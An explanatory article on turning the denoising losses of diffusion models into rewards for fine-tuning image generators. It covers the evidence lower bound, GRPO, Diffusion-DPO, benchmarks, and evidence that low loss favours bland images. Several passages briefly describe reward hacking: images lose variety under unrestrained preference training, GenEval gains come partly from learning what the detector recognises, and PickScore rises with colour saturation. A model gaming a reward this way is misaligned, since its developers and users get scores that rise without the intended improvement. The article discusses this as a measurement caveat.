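# Using the denoising losses of diffusion models as reward signals

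## What is a denoising loss, and how can it become a reward?

A diffusion model generates an image, a sound, a passage of text or a robot's movement by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Engineers train it by adding a known amount of noise to each example and having the network predict the noise they added. The denoising loss is the squared error between that prediction and the true answer. Anyone who has the model can compute the same error for any output, including one the model has just made, so researchers have also tried using it after the original training to steer the model toward outputs that people prefer. This work has produced three different methods, one of which does not use the loss as a reward.

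### Noising an output and predicting what was clean

Write x₀ for a clean output. For an image, x₀ is a long list of numbers, usually a compressed version of the picture (a "latent") that a separate decoder turns into pixels. Draw a second list ε of the same length, with every entry an independent sample from a standard normal distribution. Then pick a noise level t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

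xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean output, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. Flow matching, the variant of diffusion behind most recent image generators, uses this straight-line mixture. Other diffusion models replace 1 − t and t with other coefficients, and some papers run t from noise to clean output, so formulas from two papers often need converting before they match.

The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt c. It may predict the noise ε, the clean output x₀, or the velocity ε − x₀, which is the direction in which xₜ moves as t grows. A linear formula turns any of these predictions into the others, as *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) sets out, although the squared errors then differ by a factor that depends on t. For a model that predicts velocity, the loss for one output, one noise level and one noise draw is

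ℓ(x₀, c; t, ε) = ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

where v is the network's prediction and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the entries.

When a given output is scored, only t and ε in this expression are random, because the output and prompt are fixed and the network is deterministic. The same image can therefore get a different loss with each new draw of ε, so "the loss of an image" means an average over noise draws and noise levels, with a chosen weight for each level. During the original training, x₀ is also random, because each step draws new examples from the dataset.

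Even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because many clean pictures could have produced the same heavily noised one. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the answers consistent with xₜ, and the remaining loss comes from the distance between that average and the true answer. This distance varies from output to output, and every score built from denoising losses relies on that variation.

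To generate an output, a sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1, uses the network to predict the velocity, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching image model with 2.5 billion parameters and the usual test bed in this field, normally takes 40 steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) cuts this to 10 when generating images for training and keeps 40 for testing. The basic procedure is deterministic after the initial draw of noise, but a sampler can also add fresh noise at every step. Some training methods need this because it gives each step its own probability. Computing the denoising loss doesn't require running a sampler at all. It needs only a finished output, however that output was made, so it can also be computed for a photograph.

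Other kinds of output fit the same scheme. In robot control, reviewed in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026), x₀ is an action and the robot's current state replaces the prompt. Diffusion language models hide words instead of adding noise to them. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loss in which the model predicts the hidden words of a partly masked text. The error is a negative log-probability rather than a squared distance.

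### Fine-tuning toward a reward

A pretrained model produces plausible outputs, but its developers want good ones, such as an image with three dogs when the prompt specifies three, or a sign with the right spelling. They express this as a reward R(x, c), a number for each output x and prompt c. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π(x | c), a distribution over outputs for a given prompt, and fine-tuning shifts this distribution toward higher rewards.

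Maximising the average reward and nothing else tends to go wrong. Liu and colleagues found that when they trained on a model of human taste with no restraint, the variety of the images collapsed. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model:

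maximise E[R(x, c)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over the policy's own outputs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same outputs, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. The problem has an exact solution, which Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, state up to the constant Z:

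π\*(x | c) = π_ref(x | c)·exp(R(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt c add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π\* gives −β·KL(π ‖ π\*) + β·log Z(c). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy.

Most requirements on a reward's sign and scale follow from this formula. Adding 100 to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because Z(c) cancels it, so only differences between outputs for the same prompt matter. If image A's reward is one unit higher than image B's, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Summing a squared error over tens of thousands of latent entries ranks images the same way as averaging it, but the two rewards would produce very different models unless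 someone adjusted β to match. Flipping the reward's sign makes the model favour the worst outputs. An output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Solving the formula for the reward gives R = β·log(π\*/π_ref) + β·log Z(c). The ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to the reference model's therefore determines a reward, called the model's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

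Practical algorithms approach the optimum by trial and error. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training that Liu and colleagues carried over to flow matching, samples a group of outputs for one prompt, scores them all and computes an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less so. Subtracting the mean does the same job as Z(c), removing anything that all outputs for the prompt share. Dividing by the spread removes the units, but it can also make a trivial difference in reward cause as large an update as a big one. Two images with rewards of 0.499 and 0.501 receive the same advantages as two images with rewards of 0 and 1. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that the Flow-GRPO code divides by the spread across the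 whole batch of prompts, which keeps small differences small. Choi and colleagues don't divide by the spread, because doing so gives extra weight to prompts whose outputs are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

### Guidance at sampling time

Most image generators also rely on classifier-free guidance (CFG), which exaggerates the prompt's influence during sampling. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to predict both with the condition and with an empty placeholder ∅ in its place. At each step the sampler calculates both predictions and moves past the first one, away from the second:

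v_guided = v(∅) + s·[v(c) − v(∅)]

With s = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and image experiments often use values between 4 and 7. Guidance has a large effect on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asked for. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with a score of 0.24 without guidance in *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and 0.63 with guidance in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

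Guidance complicates any score built from denoising losses, because the images come from the guided sampler while the loss normally measures the error of the unguided prediction. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) sample with guidance but compute the error without it, and report stronger and steadier gains that way. Choi et al. and Zheng et al. train without guidance, which avoids the mismatch and halves the compute needed for sampling.

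### Three uses of the loss

The most literal approach uses the loss itself as the reward. In Kim and Cho's method, SOLACE, the model generates an image, the training code adds noise to it, and the reward is minus the logarithm of the model's error in recovering that noise. Lower error therefore gives a higher reward, which assumes that images the model denoises easily are better. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

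A second family of methods starts from comparisons, in which a person has chosen one of two outputs without scoring either. Diffusion-DPO, as *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it, trains the model to improve on the reference model's denoising loss by more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. This improvement in loss encodes an implicit reward because the reward depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities for an image, and minus a suitably weighted denoising loss can stand in for log-probability.

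In the remaining use, the reward comes from an outside source, such as a program that reads the text in an image. Reinforcement learning then has to raise or lower the probability of each output, but calculating that probability for a diffusion model takes a lot of compute, so the denoising loss is used in its place. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss on each generated image by that image's advantage, so that training lowers the loss on images with above-average rewards and raises it on the rest. The loss is separate from the reward here. An image can have both a high loss and a high reward, and the reward alone determines whether training should raise or lower its loss.

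An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A prompt asks for a sign that reads "OPEN". Image A shows a bare sign on a white wall that reads "OPFN". Image B shows a crowded street with the word spelled correctly. Suppose the model's average loss is 0.30 on A and 0.50 on B, while the reference model's is 0.32 on A and 0.45 on B.

| Use of the loss | Calculation | Direction of training |
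| --- | --- | --- |
| The loss as the reward | −log 0.30 ≈ 1.20 for A; −log 0.50 ≈ 0.69 for B | toward A |
| A difference of losses, with a person who prefers B | relative to the reference, the loss is 0.02 lower on A and 0.05 higher on B, so the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly | toward B |
| A stand-in for log-probability, with a spelling score as the reward | rewards 0.75 and 1.00, hence advantages −1 and +1 | toward B |

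The same model and pair of images thus produce opposite updates, so evidence that one use works is weak evidence that the others do.

### How experiments keep score

GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is one of three measures that recur in the image experiments. It consists of 553 template prompts that specify particular objects, counts, colours and relative positions. An image counts as correct only if an object detector and a colour classifier find every requested element. The score is an average over six kinds of task and ranges from 0 to 1.

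OCR (optical character recognition) accuracy tests whether an image contains the exact words the prompt specifies. A program reads the text in the image and counts the single-character edits needed to turn it into the target text. It then divides that count by the target's length and subtracts the result from one, with a minimum score of zero. This is how "OPFN" scored 0.75.

PickScore is a model of human preference. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained it on the choices of web app users who wrote a prompt and picked between two images. It predicted such choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing.

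PickScore has no natural units. Lee and colleagues measured a score of 22.37 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 23.47 for a version that Liu and colleagues trained directly on PickScore, so a gain of a few tenths is substantial.

Each of these measures is also used as a training reward. Liu and colleagues raised GenEval from 63% to 95% and OCR accuracy from 59% to 92% by training on those scores. These gains show that the optimisation worked, but they are weaker evidence that the images improved in ways the scorer cannot detect. A rise in GenEval is more independent evidence when the denoising loss is the only reward, because the GenEval scorer was not used in training.

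GenEval has also become less accurate as image models have changed. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements and found that GenEval's automatic score was lower than the human one by 7.4 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and by 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, largely because the detector handles newer styles of image poorly. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 audited 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. The difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.98 on this benchmark is therefore within the evaluator's error, and part of the gain may come from learning what the detector recognises.

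PickScore has a different bias. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it sometimes scores the prettier image above the one that follows the prompt. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that scores from learned preference models tend to rise with colour saturation, so an image generator can raise its score partly by making its colours stronger.

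## Why can a denoising loss stand in for the probability of an output?

Preference training and training on an outside reward both use the denoising loss in place of log-probability, because computing the exact log-probability takes much more computation. In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) computed it by solving a differential equation for each image, which typically took around 550 runs of the network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. A denoising loss takes one run per noise draw. It can replace the exact figure because the negative of a suitably weighted denoising loss, plus a constant, is a lower bound on the log-probability, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

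### From sampling paths to a squared error

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, derive the bound by treating generation as a chain. The sampler starts with pure noise and draws a series of ever cleaner versions, ending with x₀. Call the series of noisy versions a path. Many paths can end in the same output, so p(x₀) is an integral over all of them, which nobody can compute directly. (The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas here omit it.)

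The way round this is to look only at paths that the noising process would produce from x₀. Write q(path | x₀) for their distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average:

p(x₀) = E_q[ p(x₀, path) / q(path | x₀) ]

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log p(x₀) ≥ E_q[ log p(x₀, path) − log q(path | x₀) ] = ELBO(x₀)

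The right-hand side splits into a term for each end of the path and a term for each step in between. The end terms do not involve the trained network. For a step from noise level t down to a slightly lower level r, the term is minus the KL divergence between two distributions over x_r. One follows from knowing both xₜ and x₀, and the other is the model's, which depends on xₜ alone. Both are Gaussians with the same variance, because the model's step uses the same formula with the network's prediction x̂ in place of x₀. For such a pair, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, which here comes to

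½·[SNR(r) − SNR(t)]·‖x₀ − x̂(xₜ, t)‖²

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, a²/s² for a noised output xₜ = a·x₀ + s·ε.

As the steps get shorter, their sum becomes an integral over SNR. Kingma and colleagues find that doubling the number of steps improves the bound if the network is good enough, so nothing is lost by going to the limit. Two substitutions then simplify the integral. An error in the predicted clean output implies a proportional error in the predicted noise, with ‖ε − ε̂‖² = SNR·‖x₀ − x̂‖². And if λ = log SNR, a small change in SNR equals SNR·dλ. The factors of SNR cancel:

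ELBO(x₀) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ + C

The bound therefore gives every unit of log-SNR the same weight, and C collects the end terms. In flow matching, a = 1 − t and s = t, so λ = 2·log((1 − t)/t). Rewriting the integral in terms of velocity gives

ELBO(x₀) = −E[ ((1 − t)/t)·‖v(xₜ, t) − (ε − x₀)‖² ] + C

with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The weight is 9 at t = 0.1 and 1/9 at t = 0.9.

A low loss means a high ELBO, and a high ELBO guarantees a high log-probability. However, some papers use "ELBO" to mean the loss itself. Xue and colleagues, for example, define ELBO(x) as the weighted squared error and state that −log p(x) ≤ ELBO(x), so in their notation a good model has a low "ELBO".

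Song and colleagues derived the same kind of bound in a different way, and proved it for single outputs as well as for the dataset average. Reward methods need the single-output version because they score outputs one at a time. *From Atoms to Entropy* (2026) gives a compact version of this argument. Minus log p(x₀) is at most the KL divergence between the noising paths that start from x₀ and the model's sampling paths. Girsanov's theorem, a rule for comparing random processes with different drifts, then converts this divergence into a weighted squared error plus a constant.

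### A case with an exact answer

Suppose each output is a single number and the model's distribution is N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Choose the noising coefficients so that a² + s² = 1. The noised output xₜ then has mean aμ and variance 1, and the best prediction of the noise is

ε̂ = s·(xₜ − aμ)

Substituting xₜ = a·x₀ + s·ε gives a prediction error of a²·ε − a·s·(x₀ − μ). Squaring this and averaging over ε, which has mean 0 and variance 1, gives

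E(ε − ε̂)² = a⁴ + a²s²·(x₀ − μ)²

At a² = 0.5, where signal and noise are equally strong, the expected error is 0.25 + 0.25·(x₀ − μ)². This is 0.25 for an output at the centre of the distribution and 1.25 for an output two units away.

To get the bound, integrate over λ. When a² + s² = 1, the derivative of a² with respect to λ is exactly a²s². The integral of a²s² is therefore the total rise in a², from 0 at pure noise to 1 at no noise, and

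½ ∫ [a⁴ + a²s²·(x₀ − μ)²] dλ = (x₀ − μ)²/2 + constant

The negative log-density of N(μ, 1) at x₀ is (x₀ − μ)²/2 + ½·log 2π, so the weighted loss and the negative log-probability differ only by a constant.

The constant diverges as the range of λ is extended toward zero noise, because a⁴ approaches 1 there and its integral grows without limit. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2023) solves this by subtracting the denoising error for a standard Gaussian, which diverges in the same way. The difference is finite and gives an exact formula for the log-density of any continuous distribution whose best possible denoiser is known. Practical calculations stop at a finite λ, so their constant is finite.

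### When the bound is tight

The Gaussian example has no gap between the bound and the log-probability, because the network's prediction is the best possible one for N(μ, 1). In general the gap is itself a KL divergence:

log p(x₀) − ELBO(x₀) = KL( q(path | x₀) ‖ p(path | x₀) )

The gap between the log-probability of an output x₀ and the lower bound derived from the denoising loss measures how much the noising process's paths from x₀ differ from the paths the model's sampler takes when it produces x₀. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of paths have the same distribution. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (2022) likewise expresses the average gap as a divergence between path distributions.

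Song and colleagues prove that the bound becomes exact if the network's predictions at all noise levels are correct for a single distribution of clean outputs. That distribution doesn't have to match the training data, so the bound can be exact even when the model is badly wrong about what real images look like. Song and colleagues add that real networks rarely meet this condition exactly. Fine-tuning on a reward may move them further from it, because nothing in an ordinary update keeps the predictions consistent across noise levels.

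In their experiments with a baseline model on CIFAR-10, minus the log-probability averaged 3.16 bits per dimension (one colour value of one pixel), and the bound gave 3.28, a gap of 0.12. Over twelve CIFAR-10 models, the gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.13. Xue and colleagues cite this work when they call the gap relatively small, and it is small as a proportion, at under 4% for the baseline. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so 0.12 bits for each adds up to about 370 bits per image, or 256 in natural-log units, which makes the probability implied by the bound too low by a factor of about e²⁵⁶.

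These measurements also mix two distributions. The theorem covers a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, but the exact probabilities were computed for the deterministic sampler. With an imperfect network, the two samplers produce slightly different distributions, so the bound isn't guaranteed for the deterministic sampler. It did hold on average in every setting that Song and colleagues tested, which is reassuring for reward methods that generate images deterministically.

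### Comparing two models on the same output

Preference training and reward training rarely need the log-probability itself, only how it differs between the policy and the reference model, or between the policy and a slightly older copy of itself. Write L(x₀) for the weighted loss ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ. Then

log[ p_policy(x₀) / p_ref(x₀) ] ≈ L_ref(x₀) − L_policy(x₀)

As *RoboFFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, points out, the constant C cancels in the subtraction as long as it does not depend on the network's parameters, even if it depends on the output and the situation. In the Gaussian example, the subtraction also removes the a⁴ term. For an output x₀ = 2 and two models with means 0 and 1, the losses at a² = 0.5 are 1.25 and 0.5. Over all noise levels, L is lower for the second model by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which is exactly the difference in log-probability. The second model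 therefore makes the output e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable.

The log-ratio is the reference's loss minus the policy's, so it is positive when fine-tuning has lowered the loss on that output. Averaging the squared error over d entries instead of summing it makes the log-ratio d times too small. Some methods rescale the loss difference on purpose. *RoboFFT*, for example, adjusts it with a temperature before using it as a probability ratio.

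What does not cancel is any difference in tightness. McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, use the exponential of the loss difference in place of the probability ratio in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and show that

estimated ratio = true ratio × exp(old model's gap − new model's gap)

If both models have a gap of 256, the second factor is 1 and the estimated ratio is exact, even though the bounds are loose. But if an update widens the gap by only 1%, the estimated ratio is too small by a factor of about 13.

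McAllister and colleagues regard this factor as harmless or even helpful. Raising the estimated ratio for a good action must either make the action more probable or tighten the bound, and they count both as progress. *GenPO++* (2026) treats the same factor as a bias. An update follows the gradient of the log-probability minus the gradient of the gap, so in the extreme case it changes only the gap and not the action's probability. McAllister and colleagues' argument also covers only outputs that training is meant to make more probable. When training lowers an output's ELBO instead, it can do so by widening the gap, without making the output any less probable.

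The problem may be worse for diffusion language models. *GDSD* (2026) calls the gap between the lower bound and the log-probability non-negligible in these models, and lists it, along with estimation error, among the causes of biased probability ratios and collapsed training runs. *DiPOD* (2026) defines an upper bound on the log-probability, which would show how loose the lower bound is, but it has no tractable form for diffusion models, so developers would have to approximate it.

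### The unweighted loss is a different quantity

Ordinary training does not use the weights that the bound requires. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that all the common losses have the form

L_w(x₀) = ½ ∫ w(λ)·E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

and differ only in w. The ELBO corresponds to w = 1. The unweighted velocity loss of flow matching corresponds to w = t/(1 − t), which shrinks to nothing at low noise. The unweighted noise loss, with the popular "cosine" choice of a and s, has a w that peaks where signal and noise are equally strong and falls away on both sides.

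Kong and colleagues note that weighting should make no difference to a network that reaches the smallest possible error at every noise level. Weighting does, however, change the score of a particular output. Suppose a feature of the output is normally distributed with standard deviation σ instead of 1. The Gaussian calculation then gives a deviation a penalty of (x₀ − μ)²/(2σ²) under the bound and π·(x₀ − μ)²/(4σ) under the unweighted velocity loss. The penalty for a deviation of one standard deviation is thus 0.5 under the bound whatever the feature's size, but about 0.79·σ under the unweighted loss, which penalizes errors in fine details only lightly. Suppose one output is off by two standard deviations in a coarse feature with σ = 1, and another by three in a fine detail with σ = 0.1. The penalties under the bound are 2 and 4.5, which correctly ranks the first output as more probable.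 Under the unweighted loss they are 3.14 and 0.71, which reverses the ranking.

Developers accept this because the bound's own weighting tends to produce worse-looking images. When Song and colleagues switched their CIFAR-10 baseline to it, the negative log-probability improved from 3.16 to 3.06 bits per dimension, but the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rose from 3.98 to 5.18. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The bound's weighting also made the training loss much noisier until the researchers began sampling noise levels in proportion to their importance.

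Kingma and Gao defend the reweighted losses by showing that many of them are still ELBOs, only for noisier data. Let 𝓛(t) be minus the ELBO of the noised output xₜ, averaged over noise draws. The squared error at noise level t is, up to a known factor, the rate at which 𝓛(t) changes with t. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from 𝓛 to w:

L_w(x₀) = ∫ (dw/dt)·𝓛(t) dt + w(at t = 0)·𝓛(0) + constant

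If w never decreases as noise increases, every dw/dt is zero or positive, and the loss is a weighted sum of negative ELBOs for copies of the output with different amounts of noise added. The paper's title refers to data augmentation because adding noise to training examples is a common form of it. The unweighted velocity loss meets the condition. Its w is zero at t = 0, so the sum leaves out the clean output's ELBO, and the loss stands in for the log-probability of noisy copies. Added noise blurs fine features first, which explains why details affect the loss so little in the example above. The unweighted noise loss with the cosine schedule fails the condition because its w falls again at high noise, which gives some noisy copies negative weight.

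On ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels, replacing that non-monotonic weighting with a monotonic one lowered FID from 1.85 to 1.68. This improvement doesn't show that good images require a monotonic weighting, because another non-monotonic weighting, from a model called EDM, scored 1.43, the same as a version that Kingma and Gao made monotonic.

Shi and Titsias (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives*, justify the reweighted loss in a different way, without added noise. They imagine a generator that uses the trained network only from pure noise down to some level t, then jumps to a clean output with an ideal decoder, the true distribution of clean data given xₜ. Nobody can build this decoder, but it does not depend on the network, so it contributes only a constant to the ELBO during training. Fewer of the network's errors enter when it covers less of the path, and Shi and Titsias prove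 that this generator's ELBO is, on average over the data, at least as high as the standard one. A sum of these bounds, one for each t, again equals the reweighted loss plus a constant, provided that w does not decrease with noise.

Because this argument does not rely on Gaussian noise, it extends to models that hide parts of the data, as diffusion language models do. Shi and Titsias tested it on such a model with 204 million parameters, again on 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures. Training on the standard ELBO gave an FID of 6.84. The flow matching weighting reduced this to 3.43, and a simple weighting that counts each hidden element equally to 2.96. A strongly non-monotonic weighting raised it to 11.14.

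These FID results are direct evidence about training a generator, but only indirect evidence about scoring an output. For scoring, the two defences support different comparisons. In Kingma and Gao's formula, the leftover constant is essentially the same for every output, so a monotonic loss can rank several outputs under one model, as long as the user wants the log-probability of noisy copies. In Shi and Titsias's formula, the constant contains the ideal decoder's log-probability for the output, which is unknown and varies between images. This constant cancels when two models score the same image, but not when one model scores two images. Their improvement is also an average over real data, whereas reward training applies the loss to images the model generated.

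## Does a lower loss mean a better output?

Even if the denoising loss ranked outputs perfectly by log-probability, there would be little reason to expect the top-ranked outputs to be good, because a model's most probable output is usually nothing like the outputs it produces. Extending the Gaussian example from one entry to many shows this.

### The most probable output is untypical

Let an output be a list of D independent numbers, each normally distributed with variance 1, and let μ be the list of their means. Where signal and noise are equally strong, the expected errors of the separate entries add up to

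E‖ε − ε̂‖² = 0.25·D + 0.25·‖x₀ − μ‖²

The most probable output has every entry exactly at its mean, and it has the lowest possible loss, 0.25·D. In an ordinary sample, each entry is about one standard deviation from its mean, so the squared distance is close to D and the loss is close to 0.5·D, twice the minimum. The loss varies little between samples. With D = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 1,536 with a standard deviation of 20. The most probable output has a loss of 768, 39 standard deviations lower, so a sampler would never return it.

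A biased coin behaves the same way. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but real sequences typically contain about 400 tails. Each sequence like this is less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are vastly more of them.

In an image, an entry might stand for the strength of some detail, such as the grain in a wooden table, with a mean of zero. Setting that entry to zero raises the natural-log probability by 0.5 on average, however faint the detail was, so removing 1,000 independent details raises it by about 500. Removing a detail also lowers the unweighted velocity loss, though by less when the detail is faint. In this example the mean output has the lowest loss at every noise level, so it has the lowest total loss under any timestep weighting. Real images are not Gaussian, though, so experiments are needed to determine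 whether their most probable versions are also bland.

### Searching for high-density images

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. Their sampler adds fresh noise at every step until it reaches a chosen noise level, then continues with the same denoising steps without adding noise. For Gaussian data, this produces the most probable clean output given the noisy one. For real images it only approximates that output, but the approximation is good. On CIFAR-10, its result was more probable than all 512 ordinary samples in the comparison at every noise level they tried.

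The images it found were poor. Switching at high noise gave blank pictures, switching at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, and switching at low noise gave blurry photographs. The training sets contained no cartoons. For a model of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the negative log-probability averaged 1.01 bits per dimension for ordinary samples and −4.01 for the most probable set (it can be below zero because a density can exceed one). That difference of about five bits for each of 196,608 colour values adds up to almost a million bits per picture. A loose bound can't explain this, because the researchers computed these log-probabilities with the exact differential-equation method. They also saw cartoons and blur with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works on latents and takes prompts, even though they began every prompt with "A photo of".

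Karczewski and colleagues also used the face model to measure the likelihoods of 192 test photographs blurred at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They then compared the likelihoods of all 1,344 pictures, including the originals, with their file sizes after PNG compression, a rough measure of how much information a picture contains. Pictures with smaller files had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. Most of these pictures were blurred, which widens the range of both quantities, so the correlation may be weaker among untouched photographs. The researchers' explanation, that a simple picture has fewer details that could have been different, agrees with the Gaussian one.

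### Ranking ordinary outputs

A reward usually has to rank the images a model ordinarily produces, not extreme ones found by a special search. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues tested how well likelihood does this in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025). They generated 12,000 images with a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. The top images were mostly simple objects on clean backgrounds. FID, where lower is better, was 11.86 for the selected set and 11.31 for a random 10,000, so selecting by likelihood made it slightly worse. Precision, the percentage of generated images that fall within the region real images occupy in a feature space, was 58.23 for the selected set and 58.90 for the random one, a difference close to the noise between runs.

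Discarding only a sixth of the images limits how much any filter can improve the set, but other filters did improve it. A "realism" score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of real photographs, lowered FID to 9.76 and raised precision to 67.95. So the test could detect a useful score, and likelihood was not useful here. This result may not fully apply to rewards, which compare images for the same prompt. The images in the test came from all 1,000 classes, so likelihood may partly have selected classes that are easy to generate.

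Low noise levels are part of the problem. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* that likelihood depends heavily on exact pixel values, which the model determines at low noise, while perceived quality depends mostly on global structure, which it determines at high noise. On CIFAR-10, they used a model known for image quality for most of the denoising, then switched to a likelihood-trained model for the last, almost invisible noise. When the second model covered only the lowest 4% of the noise schedule, the negative log-likelihood improved from 3.21 to 3.09 bits per dimension, and they report that FID was unaffected. That is an improvement of about 370 bits per image from changes nobody would notice. The experiment compares models rather than images, but a score that depends this much on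 invisible detail is unlikely to track what people see.

Subtracting the average reward for a prompt, as GRPO does, doesn't stop the reward from favoring plain images, because the plainest image in the group still has the lowest loss. Kim and Cho's SOLACE, which rewards low loss directly, therefore relies on the doubtful premise that a lower loss means a better image.

### Subtracting the loss without the prompt

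A model trained for classifier-free guidance can also denoise an image with the empty placeholder ∅ in place of the prompt. With L as the ELBO-weighted loss, consider the score

S(x₀, c) = L(x₀, ∅) − L(x₀, c)

The score S, which is the loss without the prompt minus the loss with it, is positive when the prompt makes the image easier to denoise. Since −L stands in for log-probability, S approximates log[p(x₀ | c)/p(x₀)], which equals log[p(c | x₀)/p(c)] by Bayes' theorem. For a fixed prompt, p(c) is the same for every image, so S ranks images by how probable the prompt is given each image. An image of a blank wall is just as easy to denoise without the prompt as with it, so its simplicity does not raise S.

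What remains measures only how well an output fits the prompt. Suppose half of a model's outputs answer prompt c and half answer another prompt, and the two kinds differ in only one entry, x, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean +1 for c and −1 for the other prompt. Then p(c | x₀) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This probability is 0.88 for a typical output for c, at x = 1, and almost exactly 1 for an output at x = 10, nine standard deviations above the mean for c. The other entries have the same distribution for both prompts, so they don't affect the probability, even if they are blurred or nonsensical. Training on S alone could therefore reward outputs that exaggerate the features that distinguish the prompt. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the same contrast during sampling, so some of the gain from such a reward might merely reproduce the effect of guidance.

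*Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer, Poole-Dayan et al., 2023) compared the two scores directly, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an unweighted loss. The task was to pick which of several pictures matched a caption, which is very close to what a reward must do. The last column of the table shows results for OpenCLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with captions.

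| Test (accuracy in %) | Guessing | Lowest loss | Loss with prompt minus loss without | OpenCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr30K: ten similar photographs | 10 | 11.1 | 61.5 | 79.9 |
| SVO: two pictures that differ in the verb | 50 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| ImageCoDe: ten very similar pictures | 10 | 8.9 | 42.5 | 69.8 |
| Winoground: two captions, two pictures | 25 | 0.25 | 10.2 | 11.25 |

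The absolute loss was no better than guessing on the first three tests, and the Winoground results show why. Each of Winoground's 400 examples has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. An example counts as correct only if the method matches both captions to the right pictures. The absolute loss scored 0.25%, or one example in 400. In nearly all the others, the picture that was easier to denoise had the lower loss even with the other picture's caption. Krojer and colleagues conclude that the loss depends almost entirely on the image. Subtraction fixes much of this, but its score of 10.2% is still below the 25% expected from random guessing, as is OpenCLIP's score.

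### What diffusion classifiers can and cannot recognise

The reverse task, in which the image is fixed and the candidates are prompts, provides more evidence. The loss without a prompt is the same for every candidate, so the prompt with the lowest loss also has the highest S. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a classifier this way, with the same noise draws for every prompt and no extra training. The classifier reached 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 87.3% on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, below OpenCLIP's 76.8% and 94.6%. On the caption half of Winoground, which tests matching each picture to the right caption, it scored 38.5%, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP and 89.5% for humans. A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet reached 79.1% on ImageNet, slightly above the 77.7% of ResNet-101,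 a standard classifier.

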